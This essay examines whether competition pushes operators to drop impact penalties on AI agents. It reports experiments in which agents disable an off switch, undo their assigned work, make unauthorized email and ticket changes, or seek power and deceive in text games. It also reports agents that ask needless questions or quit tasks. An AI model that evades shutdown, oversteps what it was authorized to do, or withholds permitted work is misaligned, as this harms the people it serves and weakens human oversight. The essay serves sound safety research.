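# Whether competition drives out AI agents that are penalized for their side effects

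## The argument that competition drives out restrained agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting on its own, for example by writing and running code, sending messages, placing orders or steering a robot, often over many steps and with little supervision. The people who set the goal rarely list everything the agent should leave alone, and damage to anything they omitted is a side effect. One proposed remedy is an *impact penalty*, which subtracts a term from the agent's objective in proportion to how much its actions change the world compared with a baseline, such as doing nothing. Large disruptions count against the agent even when nobody foresaw them.

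Most research on impact penalties is about how to define them so that they work. Whether anyone would keep using them is a separate question. A *restrained* agent is one that runs under a penalty or an equivalent limit. It may accomplish less for its *operator*, the firm, state or person who deploys it and gains from its work. If rival operators do better with unrestrained agents, restraint could disappear from use even if it works as intended.

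### How an impact penalty works

An early formal proposal came from two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, started from goals that are harmless in a weak system and dangerous in a very powerful one. Shutting down the internet, for example, is a thorough way to filter spam. Instead of listing forbidden acts, they gave the agent this objective:

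U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the agent changes the world, and μ is the weight given to that change. They capped u at a level the agent can approach without great difficulty and left R uncapped, so that success at the task cannot outweigh unlimited disruption. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To compare that world with the actual one, they suggested describing both with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measuring how much the AI's presence changes the probabilities of the values those variables take.

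Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a version that a learning agent can compute, at least in small test environments. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task and can even be random. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could achieve that goal after the action it is considering, and how well it could achieve it after doing nothing instead. The agent then maximizes:

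task reward − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best attainable value of auxiliary goal i after action a in situation s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues also divide the sum by a scaling term so that the arbitrary units of the auxiliary goals do not matter. In their running example, a factory robot that breaks a machine that could have made many kinds of widget lowers the attainable value of many goals at once and incurs a large penalty. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that evades shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that.

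The weights μ and λ play the same role. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) put most proposals into one template, the specified reward minus λ times the distance from a baseline. This section uses λ for all of them from here on. The idea has since moved beyond toy environments. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted it to agents built on language models.

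Suppose a firm's agent can finish a job in two ways. The fast way earns 10 units of task reward and has an impact of 6, because it overwrites files that strangers rely on. The careful way earns 8 and has an impact of 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.2, the fast way scores 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 and the careful way 8 − 0.2 = 7.8, so the agent overwrites the files. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 7 and 7.5, so the agent takes the careful way. The two ways score the same at λ = 0.4, where the penalty on the fast way's 5 extra units of impact equals its 2 extra units of reward. But customers pay for the job rather than the penalized score, and at λ = 0.5 they get 8 units when they could have had 10.

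Agents can be cautious in other ways, and evidence about one kind of caution does not necessarily apply to another. An agent that refuses a request does not take on the job at all. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) give the example of a "harmless" assistant politely declining to help build a bomb. An agent under an impact penalty normally accepts the job but changes how it does it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, however. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) liken ChatGPT's refusals to the do-nothing action in the formulas above.

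Requiring human approval for certain actions leaves the agent's objective unchanged, so its drawbacks are delays and the need for staff. Lindner and colleagues treat it as an alternative to a penalty, though they suggest combining the two by having the agent ask its designer when the penalty is high. Slowing the development of new models is less closely related to a penalty because it affects what developers build and when, whereas a penalty governs how an existing agent behaves. A government or company could adopt either without the other.

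### Who pays for restraint and who benefits

The usual term for this disadvantage is *alignment tax*, which the EA Forum's entry defines as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. For example, if a speed limiter makes a delivery van complete fewer deliveries in a day, the lost deliveries are the tax. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) separates the difficulty of building a safer system from how well it performs once built, and requires a safety method to be competitive on both. The worry about impact penalties is mostly about performance. An agent that overestimates its impact holds back more than it needs to, and Naiff and Goel count the lost capability as an alignment tax.

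Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses to the "alignment tax", the disadvantage of building an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. One is to get developers to accept the tax, and the other is to reduce it. According to the argument about competition, the first response will fail wherever the tax has not been reduced enough.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the decision-maker. For example, a speeding delivery van endangers cyclists, who never agreed to the risk and get no compensation from the delivery company. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the concept to distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system is *directly* aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially* aligned if it also considers everyone else it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation model built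 to maximize engagement on a social network does exactly what its developer wants, and the developer leaves it unchanged after learning that it sharply increases political polarization.

That distinction matters because an unrestrained agent may be working properly, with nothing for its operator to fix. The harm that competition leaves in place is *third-party harm*, which is damage to someone who is neither the operator nor the operator's customer.

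Externalities can also be good. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent running a chemical plant that finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost alongside its other work. A penalty on all impact would discourage the agent from capturing it. The benefit of restraint to outsiders is therefore the harm it prevents minus the unplanned good it blocks.

### The three premises

The argument runs as follows.

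1. The penalty lowers the performance that the operator gets paid for.
2. Operators with better-performing agents gain share, or others imitate them.
3. The benefits of restraint fall mostly on other people, and nothing returns them to the operator.

Therefore the share of restrained agents falls.

The first premise holds only when the penalty changes what the agent does and the change lowers what it earns. If the careful way of doing the job above had also earned 10, any λ above zero would have prevented the damage without reducing what the agent earned. Lindner and colleagues warn that too large a λ makes an agent less effective and too small a λ leaves the side effects in place. The size of the range between the two has to be measured, and it probably differs from task to task.

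The second premise describes *competitive selection*, in which people copy, fund or keep the types of agent that make their operators more successful. This can happen without anyone deciding against safety. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports an experiment that implements this process literally, by removing bankrupt agents from a market and replacing them with new ones. Real firms can respond well before bankruptcy. A penalty weight is a single number in software, so an operator who sees a competitor pull ahead can lower it within hours.

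The argument then depends on the third premise, that the operator does not bear all the damage its agent causes. If it did, self-interest would be enough to make it choose a sensible λ. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, gives a reason to accept the premise: the public typically bears the harm from hazards such as disinformation, and the organizations deploying the models may have to answer for it only when a court finds them liable. But the premise can fail. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection favors full alignment once rewards targeted at aligned systems cover the cost of alignment.

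Let c be what an operator loses by running the penalty, and t what the operator gains from customers, courts or regulators by running it, including avoided fines and lawsuits. Competition works against restraint when t is smaller than c and favors it when t is larger. People who make the argument usually assume that t is near zero.

The argument implies that the share of restrained agents falls, but not how fast, or whether it stops somewhere above zero. The decline could also go unnoticed, because an industry could keep its penalties while lowering the weights until they no longer alter a decision. The agent with λ = 0.2 in the example runs under an impact penalty and overwrites the files anyway.

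Clients select which firms get work. For example, two software contractors might bid for the same maintenance work, one of them using agents that leave shared components alone but deliver more slowly. The client sees each contractor's quote and delivery date, but the others who depend on those components have no part in the decision.

For a **state**, performance means military and economic strength relative to rivals, and no court can reliably hold states liable for the harm they cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the idea to the race between the United States and China, describing the alignment tax as a burden on speed that both sides rationally minimize. As evidence, it cites leading laboratories that have shut down safety teams. This evidence concerns how companies develop models, so it gives the argument about deployed agents some support, but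 only by analogy.

A single user faces a smaller version of the same choice when asking an agent to book a good restaurant table for Friday night. An unrestrained agent books six restaurants and cancels five an hour before dinner, while a restrained one books a single table, which may be worse. The user has a better evening with the first agent, but the restaurants and other diners lose out. No operator goes out of business, but the user stays with the assistant that gets results, and its provider notices which settings keep customers.

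### Why this matters for gradual disempowerment

This argument is part of a broader concern about people losing influence to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over that work, the need disappears and people lose much of their influence, even if no AI seizes power. Competition drives this process because companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that hand over control, and states face the same pressure from other states. Kulveit and colleagues discuss limits on AI influence in general, not impact penalties, but both face the same difficulty that a safeguard does little if few agents keep it, even if it works in every agent that has it. If only some countries give up the economic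 benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least say. The incentive to get around a limit also grows with the value it sacrifices, so Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

Even if every AI agent had an impact penalty, that might not be enough to protect human interests. On one account, societies can drift away from those interests while each AI system correctly follows its own local instructions. An impact penalty compares an agent's action with that same agent doing nothing. By that measure, an agent that takes over one clerk's filing changes very little, even if a million others are doing the same. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes this account, criticizing the mechanisms behind it and another such scenario, and notes that accounts of this kind assume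 AI progress continues without interruption.

### The case that caution pays

On the opposing view, the first premise misdescribes performance, because buyers do not pay for task reward alone. A bank that hires an agent to reconcile its accounts is also paying for the agent to leave its records intact. If the files in the earlier example had belonged to the client, the fast method would have been the worse product. Much of the harm that a penalty prevents would fall on the customer, who has good reason to avoid it. Where the harm would fall on a stranger, a court can make the operator pay, and a regulator can bar a reckless operator from the market. On this view t is large, and operators who switch off their penalties are removing a feature that customers want.

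The tax may even be negative. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which proposes designing AI systems around legal rules and principles, raises the possibility of an "alignment subsidy" if such systems perform better, but leaves the question open. Two results hint at this possibility. Askell and colleagues found that prompting large models to be helpful, honest and harmless reduced their performance on other tests little or not at all, though that was in 2021 and involved a prompt, not a penalty. In the *MemeEconomy* (2026) tournament of ten competing agents, those that made the fewest harmful choices finished at the top.

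Markets might also restrain agents through prices. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, from the Bank for International Settlements, Pinter (2026) models firms whose agents divert computing capacity from productive work to tasks that only raise the agents' own scores. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI service to combine with labor, so they hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable at the margin. To the extent that the agents value profit, this gives them some reason to return to the work their owners intended.

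But this mechanism protects only the owner's own income. Pinter also lets diversion raise the probability of a loss that hits every firm at once, and the discipline is weaker against that risk. Each investor takes the common risk as given and ignores how much their own agents add to it, so in the model's basic version the market can build more AI capacity than is good for people. This is an example of the third premise, in a model that begins with the case for markets.

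The two sides can agree that customers will pay to avoid damage to themselves. They disagree about damage to strangers and about what buyers can see. A client cannot infer the penalty weight λ from a finished job, because an agent with a high λ and an agent that happened to break nothing this time deliver the same result. If buyers cannot tell the agents apart, they will pay both operators the same price, though only one operator has borne the cost of the penalty.

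## What an impact penalty costs the operator

How much an operator loses by running a penalty depends on the penalty weight λ and on what other ways there are of doing the job. Suppose an agent can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Score under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 10 − 6λ |
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 8 − 2λ |
| Minimal | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Below λ = 0.5 the agent takes the fast plan, so the penalty reduces neither the operator's output nor the side effects. At 0.5 the fast and careful plans both score 7. Between 0.5 and 1.5 the agent takes the careful plan, and the operator gets 8 units of work instead of 10, a loss of 20%. The careful and minimal plans tie at 1.5, and above that the agent takes the minimal plan and the loss is 50%.

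The operator's loss comes in jumps because changing λ matters only when it changes which plan the agent chooses. An operator running at λ = 1.4 gains nothing by copying a competitor who runs at 0.6, since both agents choose the careful plan. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4, though, switches the agent to the fast plan and raises output by a quarter. Each threshold equals the reward given up per unit of impact avoided. Moving from fast to careful gives up 2 units of reward to avoid 4 units of impact, or 0.5 per unit, and moving from careful to minimal gives up 1.5 per unit. The agent makes every reduction in impact that gives up less than λ per unit. It starts with those that give up the least per unit, so the average sacrifice per unit of impact avoided rises as the agent becomes more restrained.

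Without the careful plan, the agent would keep the fast plan until λ reached 0.83, then switch to the minimal plan and lose half its reward. If instead someone found a plan that earned 9.9 with an impact of 1, any λ between 0.02 and 4.9 would reduce the impact by five sixths and the reward by 1%.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the examples of a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer path, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A good penalty weight makes breaking the vase not worth the time saved, but still leaves the omelette worth making.

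### Early tests in small simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. For each possible state, the agent estimates how easily it could reach that state now and how easily it could have reached it after doing nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it brings a much larger penalty than moving the vase to a table.

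Researchers tested the reachability penalty in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Without a penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner. With the reachability penalty, it took the longer route and lost a point for each extra step. In another gridworld, a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, the route that left a customer's dish alone was as short as the one that disturbed it, so the agent could avoid the side effect without losing any points.

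The researchers achieved those small losses by tuning the penalties with information that an operator would lack. For each penalty in each gridworld, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent, which covered everything the designer cared about, including damage. An operator who cannot foresee what an agent might damage has no such score to use for tuning.

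A faulty penalty can also lead an agent to undo the work the operator wanted done. In one gridworld, the agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase fell and broke. Some penalties compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, where the vase breaks. Agents under those penalties collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This behavior disappeared when the penalty instead compared each action with doing nothing at that moment.

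*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) used a larger and less predictable world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many live neighbors they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns, which earn it nothing, are often in its way. The deliberately simple penalty subtracted λ from the agent's reward for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals.

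| Task | Share of task completed at λ = 0 / 1.0 / 1.5 | Damage to green patterns at λ = 0 / 1.0 / 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Building, static world | 48% / 42% / 26% | 35% / 21% / 13% |
| Removing, static world | 76% / 70% / 49% | 27% / 19% / 12% |
| Building, random elements | 48% / 29% / 3% | 27% / 23% / 7% |
| Removing, random elements | 76% / 29% / 1% | 28% / 10% / 1% |

The paper reports that the penalty "almost always reduces agent performance". In the static building task, a penalty weight of 1.0 reduced the agent's output by an eighth and prevented 40% of the damage. Raising the weight to 1.5 reduced output by nearly half and prevented 63% of the damage. The agent also took longer in the static removal task, where it needed 153 steps per level at a weight of 1.0, up from 69 without a penalty.

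The collapse in the levels with random elements had a different cause. New cells kept appearing by themselves, and because the penalty compared everything with the starting state, the agent was penalized for changes it had not made. On a separate navigation task, a weight of only 0.1 cut the share of levels finished from 64.0% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to the green patterns. An operator in that position would lose performance to a bad measurement without getting a more restrained agent.

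A better measurement made a large difference. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used the same SafeLife world but applied the auxiliary-goal penalty from *Conservative Agency*, with a single goal that their system derived from random exploration. They compared the result with an agent that the same learning method had trained on the task alone:

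- In a building task with random elements, the penalized agent earned 111% of the reward with 39% of the side effects.
- In an easy removal task it matched the other agent's reward but prevented only about a quarter of the side effects.
- In a building task crowded with green cells it earned less, caused 63% of the side effects, and took about 780 steps per level where the other agent took 472.

On the easiest building task, the agent kept 98% of the reward at the default settings, with just over half the side effects. Raising the penalty weight fivefold made it more conservative, and at still higher weights it stopped moving.

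A penalty can raise an agent's output only if the agent has not already found the best plan for its task, since no other plan does better. These agents had not found the best plan, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to push their learning in a useful direction. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. Turner and colleagues answer that this may be true of optimal agents but need not be true of agents that learn imperfectly. If so, the gain will probably shrink as agents get better at their tasks.

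### Agents built on language models

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text adventure games. The player picks from a short list of actions at each step, and annotators labeled the actions for harms such as killing, deception and theft. Overman and Bayati tried their version of an impact penalty on two of these games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each action for its likely reward in the game, and five overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated it on dimensions such as harm and honesty. The penalty grew with the distance between an action's ratings and those of the safest action available.

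The operator sets a tolerable rate of avoidable violations, and the software sets λ. It raises λ after a violation and lowers it after a clean step, so that the rate settles near the operator's target. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5 ± 8.2% | 54.0 ± 7.3 | 30.0 ± 0.0% | 435.0 ± 0.0 |
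| Target 15% | 12.7 ± 3.4% | 55.5 ± 7.6 | 12.0 ± 3.6% | 343.3 ± 42.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9 ± 2.7% | 49.0 ± 8.3 | 8.2 ± 1.1% | 332.2 ± 41.6 |
| Target 5% | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 39.5 ± 12.9 | 6.1 ± 1.0% | 316.2 ± 60.9 |
| Always the safest action | 0.0% | 35.0 ± 8.1 | 0.0% | 250.0 ± 80.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the penalty removed about two fifths of the violations with no visible loss of reward. The difference between 54.0 and 55.5 is well within the error margins, and even the drop to 49.0 could be due to chance. Going from 10.9% to 6.2% reduced the remaining reward by about a fifth, but that figure is also rough, given a margin of ±12.9.

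In *Pendragon Rising*, even the first cut in violations, from 30% to 12%, reduced the reward by 21%, or about 5 units per percentage point. Cutting the last six points reduced it by about 11 units per point. An operator who had tried only the first game would have concluded that moderate restraint doesn't reduce the reward.

Office work is closer to what customers pay agents to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user authorized. A program replays every change the agent made, checks whether the job got done, and separately flags any change outside the list. In one task, a client has complained by email about a technical fault, and the user asks the agent to reply. Four of the eleven models in the study sent the reply and then, without being asked, commented on an internal ticket about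 the fault.

The eleven models completed 89.2% of tasks overall and made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. Task success stayed between 85.6% and 95.5%, while the rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes three times as often.

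So an agent can avoid side effects and still get the work done. But these models differ in much besides caution, so their results don't show that an operator can make a given agent more careful without a drawback. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro hint at one. On tasks with clear instructions, it stopped to ask a needless question 17.3% of the time, more than any other model.

A smaller experiment in the same paper varied only how cautious the models were told to be. The researchers told three models to stop and ask before any change visible outside the workspace, or any change to something the user had not named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, and task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. SABench scores every ambiguous task as completed, so the whole drop in completion came from the 70 of the 115 tasks that had clear instructions, where completion fell by 21 to 27 points.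 Some of this drop is delay rather than lost work, since a real user would answer the question and the agent would carry on.

A milder instruction, to list all intended changes before making any, lowered completion by only 2 to 7 points, but it reduced unauthorized changes by a statistically significant amount in just one of the three models. In that model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, it nearly halved unauthorized changes while lowering completion by less than 2 points, which is about as good a tradeoff as any in this literature.

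Quitting a task is a blunter restraint than an impact penalty. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios with vague instructions and high stakes, such as transferring money or giving someone access to a house. When told to quit whenever they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, the agents scored an average of 0.40 higher on safety and 0.03 lower on helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3.

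Results varied widely around the averages. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the scenarios, more than doubled its safety score and lost almost no helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58% of them, and its helpfulness fell by more than a quarter, from 1.16 to 0.85. Three Llama models hardly ever quit, and their small gains in helpfulness offset part of the other models' losses. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 in helpfulness on average and gained 0.64 in safety.

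That is still a good trade, but the scenarios favored it. All were designed to be underspecified and risky, and most of the agents scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before anyone told them to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that the agents mostly abandoned tasks they would have done badly anyway. A firm that does mostly routine work would lose much more if its agent quit at the same rate, though a sensible agent would presumably quit routine work less often.

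### The case that the tax is small or negative

Other research measures the alignment tax on the models themselves. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the tax is negative when safety training raises the score.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay, argues that safety work has already made AI models more useful. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, but it also made GPT-4 far more useful than the raw model. All the key labs adopted it, and the essay suggests they did so to stay competitive, probably not out of concern about catastrophe. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that this kind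 of training improved large models and reduced performance only in those below about 10 billion parameters.

The underlying reasoning is sound but incomplete. A raw language model can produce a much wider range of text than a trained assistant, but most of that range is worthless to customers, who will give it up for reliability. Other capabilities, such as making plans for the next billion years, are ones no firm today would pay extra for, so forbidding them would cost a firm nothing.

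Readers of the essay raised two objections that bear on impact penalties. One was that human feedback combines training to be helpful with training to be harmless. If raters were told to reward only helpfulness, capability would probably not suffer and might improve. On this view, gains from the helpfulness training offset a loss from the harmlessness training. The other objection was that a safety method that improves a model still has a net cost if spending the same money elsewhere would have improved the model more. The essay's reply is that some safety methods may turn out to be the cheapest way to improve a model, though it concedes that developers will still face choices between a little more performance and a little more safety.

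That concession matters a great deal for impact penalties. An operator cannot easily remove a trained model's harmlessness while keeping the rest of what it learned, but the operator can set the penalty's weight, λ, to zero and keep the model, along with whatever it gained from safety training.

More recent work supports a modest version of the optimistic view. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's early training data improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It adds that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little to reduce the model's capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of the tax measure different parts of the trade-off, and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that a loss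 is unavoidable. But comparing test scores before and after training does not measure what an agent gives up by avoiding side effects, such as changes to a stranger's files.

### Preventing breakage and limiting influence

An impact penalty restrains two things, and only the first, breakage, is likely to be a small loss to the operator. No operator wants a box stuck in a corner or a stray email to a client for its own sake. To prevent such damage, the operator gives up only the shortcut that causes it, which is often worth little compared with the job.

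The second is gains in influence, such as money, customers, territory or access to systems. The penalty that Turner and colleagues use counts these gains as well as losses. But if a firm deploys an agent to win customers from its rivals, that gain is what the firm wants, and no lower-impact plan would achieve it.

Suppose each customer an agent wins brings a reward of 1 and an impact of 2, because the extra revenue lets the agent do more. If the impact penalty has weight λ, winning n customers scores n − 2λn, or n(1 − 2λ). The agent pursues every customer it can get when λ is below 0.5 and none when λ is above 0.5. No weight makes it stop at a moderate share. In real markets, the last customers are harder to win than the first, so a penalized agent would stop sooner than an unpenalized one. The operator still loses the revenue from every customer the agent leaves, and a rival may collect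 it. A state whose agents compete for territory would face the same problem.

Most of the experiments measured breakage. The gridworld and SafeLife results are about boxes, vases and green cells, and SABench counts unauthorized changes to emails, calendars and tickets. The quitting study scored risks such as financial loss and breaches of privacy. Overman and Bayati counted ethical violations such as theft and manipulation, which can bring influence, but they did not measure influence.

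*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in ten MACHIAVELLI games and scored their power, a total that includes money, physical power and social influence, on an index where an agent choosing at random gets 100. Agents trained only to win points scored 164 for power and earned 29.7% of the points available. Other agents were trained with a penalty on actions that a classifier flagged as immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. They scored 106 for power, which removed nearly all the excess over the random level, and earned 27.7% of the points, about 7% fewer than the agents trained without the penalty.

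The method of restraint mattered as much as the amount. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the unpenalized agents away from harmful actions during play, giving the steering and the agent's own preferences equal weight, power fell to 96, but points fell by almost half, to 15.6%. Perhaps agents that train under a penalty have time to learn other ways to earn points, while steering pushes an agent away from the only way it has learned. Steering the penalized agents in the opposite direction brought some harmful behaviors, including deception and killing, back close to their original levels without retraining, so an operator who inherited a restrained agent could use steering to undo some of its restraint.

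The 7% figure is the best evidence that an agent can limit its influence without losing much performance, but it comes from games with a fixed script. Each story's writer decided in advance how many points there were and what would earn them. No other player takes the money or status that the agent declines and grows stronger from it. The small loss suggests that most of the points in these games did not depend on power, whereas success in a contest for customers or territory mostly would.

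An operator might respond by penalizing only losses, which would discourage breakage and leave the agent free to win customers. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every change can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does. They also tested both penalties in a gridworld where the agent could disable its off switch to finish its task. When the penalties were measured against a baseline of inaction from the start, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for every change left it alone.

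## How a small disadvantage changes the mix of agents in use

An operator whose agents do 8 units of work while a rival's do 10 gets a fifth less output, but it has not yet lost market share. For restraint to disappear, that loss has to change the mix of agents in use. This can happen in four ways, which work at very different speeds. Operators can reinvest their profits, so that the more profitable ones grow faster. Rivals can imitate whoever is doing well. Operators that lose money can close, and customers can switch to competitors.

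### From lower profit to a smaller share

Reinvestment is the easiest to calculate. Suppose restrained and unrestrained operators each start with half the market, and every operator has capital of 100. The unrestrained ones make a profit of 10 per period and the restrained ones 8. All of them put the whole profit back into the business, so they grow by 10% and 8%. The odds of restraint (the restrained share divided by the unrestrained share) start at 1 and shrink by the same factor each period:

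odds after t periods = (1.08 / 1.10)ᵗ

The restrained operators' share falls from half to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, in about 120 periods, and from 10% to 1% in about 130 more. Their business still doubles every nine periods, but the other group's grows faster. The fall from half to 10% takes about ten years if a period is a month, and about 120 years if it is a year, which is longer than most industries stay recognizable.

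The result also depends on what operators do with their profits. If they all pay half to shareholders, growth falls to 5% for unrestrained operators and 4% for restrained ones, and the same decline takes about 230 periods. Thin margins speed up the decline. Suppose each unrestrained operator earns its profit of 10 from revenue of 50 and costs of 40. If restraint cuts output and revenue by 20% but leaves costs unchanged, the restrained operator has revenue of 40 and no profit. It stops growing, and the restrained share falls from half to a tenth in about 23 periods.

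Operators shut down only when their profit falls below some threshold. An operator that makes a profit of 8 instead of 10 has no reason to close, but one that makes no profit is a single bad period away from losing money. Agents penalized for their side effects could therefore stay in use for years in an industry with comfortable margins, then disappear quickly in a price war.

Imitation needs no capital, so it can be much faster than reinvestment. Suppose each restrained operator looks at one other operator each period, picked at random, and has a 10% chance of dropping its own penalty if that operator is unrestrained. The restrained share then falls from half to a tenth in about 22 periods. The size of the profit gap does not affect this result, because imitators only need to believe that the other operator is doing better and that its lack of restraint is the reason.

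Small gaps in growth are hard to notice, though. If each operator's growth randomly varies up or down by about ten percentage points per period, an unrestrained operator with a two-point advantage outgrows a restrained one in only about 56% of comparisons. Operators who copied whoever did better last period would then adopt restraint nearly as often as they abandoned it. They would also have to guess which of the winner's many habits had caused its faster growth.

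Because customers choose by comparing offers, a small disadvantage can have a large effect. A contractor whose bid is 2% higher than a rival's may lose the whole job. But a customer that has built its systems around one provider's agents may not notice a 2% difference for years.

### Chance in a market with few operators

The growth calculation treats market shares as smooth quantities. When there are only a few operators, luck matters more. The standard model for this is the Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran. At each step one operator wins a follower, with a probability proportional to its success, and the follower takes the place of an operator picked at random. Sooner or later everyone is of the same type. If a single newcomer is r times as successful as the others in a market of N operators, the probability that its type takes over is

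(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

With 20 operators and a 2% edge (r = 1.02), an unrestrained newcomer's type has about a 6.0% chance of taking over, compared with 5% (1/20) if it had no edge. It therefore dies out about 94 times in 100, even though it makes more money. An edge this small greatly improves the newcomer's relative chances only when there are many operators. In a market of 1,000, it raises the probability of takeover from 0.1% to about 2.0%, a twentyfold increase.

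A single unrestrained operator is unlikely to succeed, but the chance that at least one does rises with the number of attempts. After 12 separate attempts, it is more likely than not that one has succeeded, and after 38 the probability passes 90%. Newcomers with no edge would need 14 and 45 attempts to reach the same levels, so most of this effect comes from repetition and very little from selection. If unrestrained newcomers keep arriving and restrained ones never do, restraint will eventually disappear even if it puts operators at no disadvantage.

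The mix therefore depends on how often restrained operators enter a market that has lost them. A restrained newcomer among 19 unrestrained operators has a 4.1% chance of taking over. If both types attempt entry equally often, and each attempt plays out before the next begins, the market spends about 59% of its time wholly unrestrained and 41% wholly restrained. With 200 operators, the unrestrained share rises to 98%. In a market of 20, a 20% edge for unrestrained operators raises it to 97%.

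In practice, agents without a penalty probably enter more often than agents with one, because setting λ to zero takes a moment, while restoring a penalty requires a way of measuring impact that works for the job. N counts independent decisions, so it can be smaller than the number of companies using agents. If thousands of companies rent their agents from five providers, and the providers set the penalty weights, N is closer to five. Chance then has a large effect on the mix, and one provider's decision changes a large share of the agents in use.

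### Natural selection or domestication

The best-known evolutionary version of the argument comes from Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The paper relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Penalty weights can meet all three because operators choose different weights, an updated agent usually keeps its predecessor's weights, and the weights affect how well the agent sells.

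Hendrycks predicts that selection will favor agents with weaker constraints, because they will generally do better. In his example, one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also break the law when that helps them. This argument holds for an agent that plans perfectly and whose rivals and customers do not react. But the SafeLife agents that earned more under a penalty were imperfect learners, and a customer who knows that an agent will break rules may not hire it.

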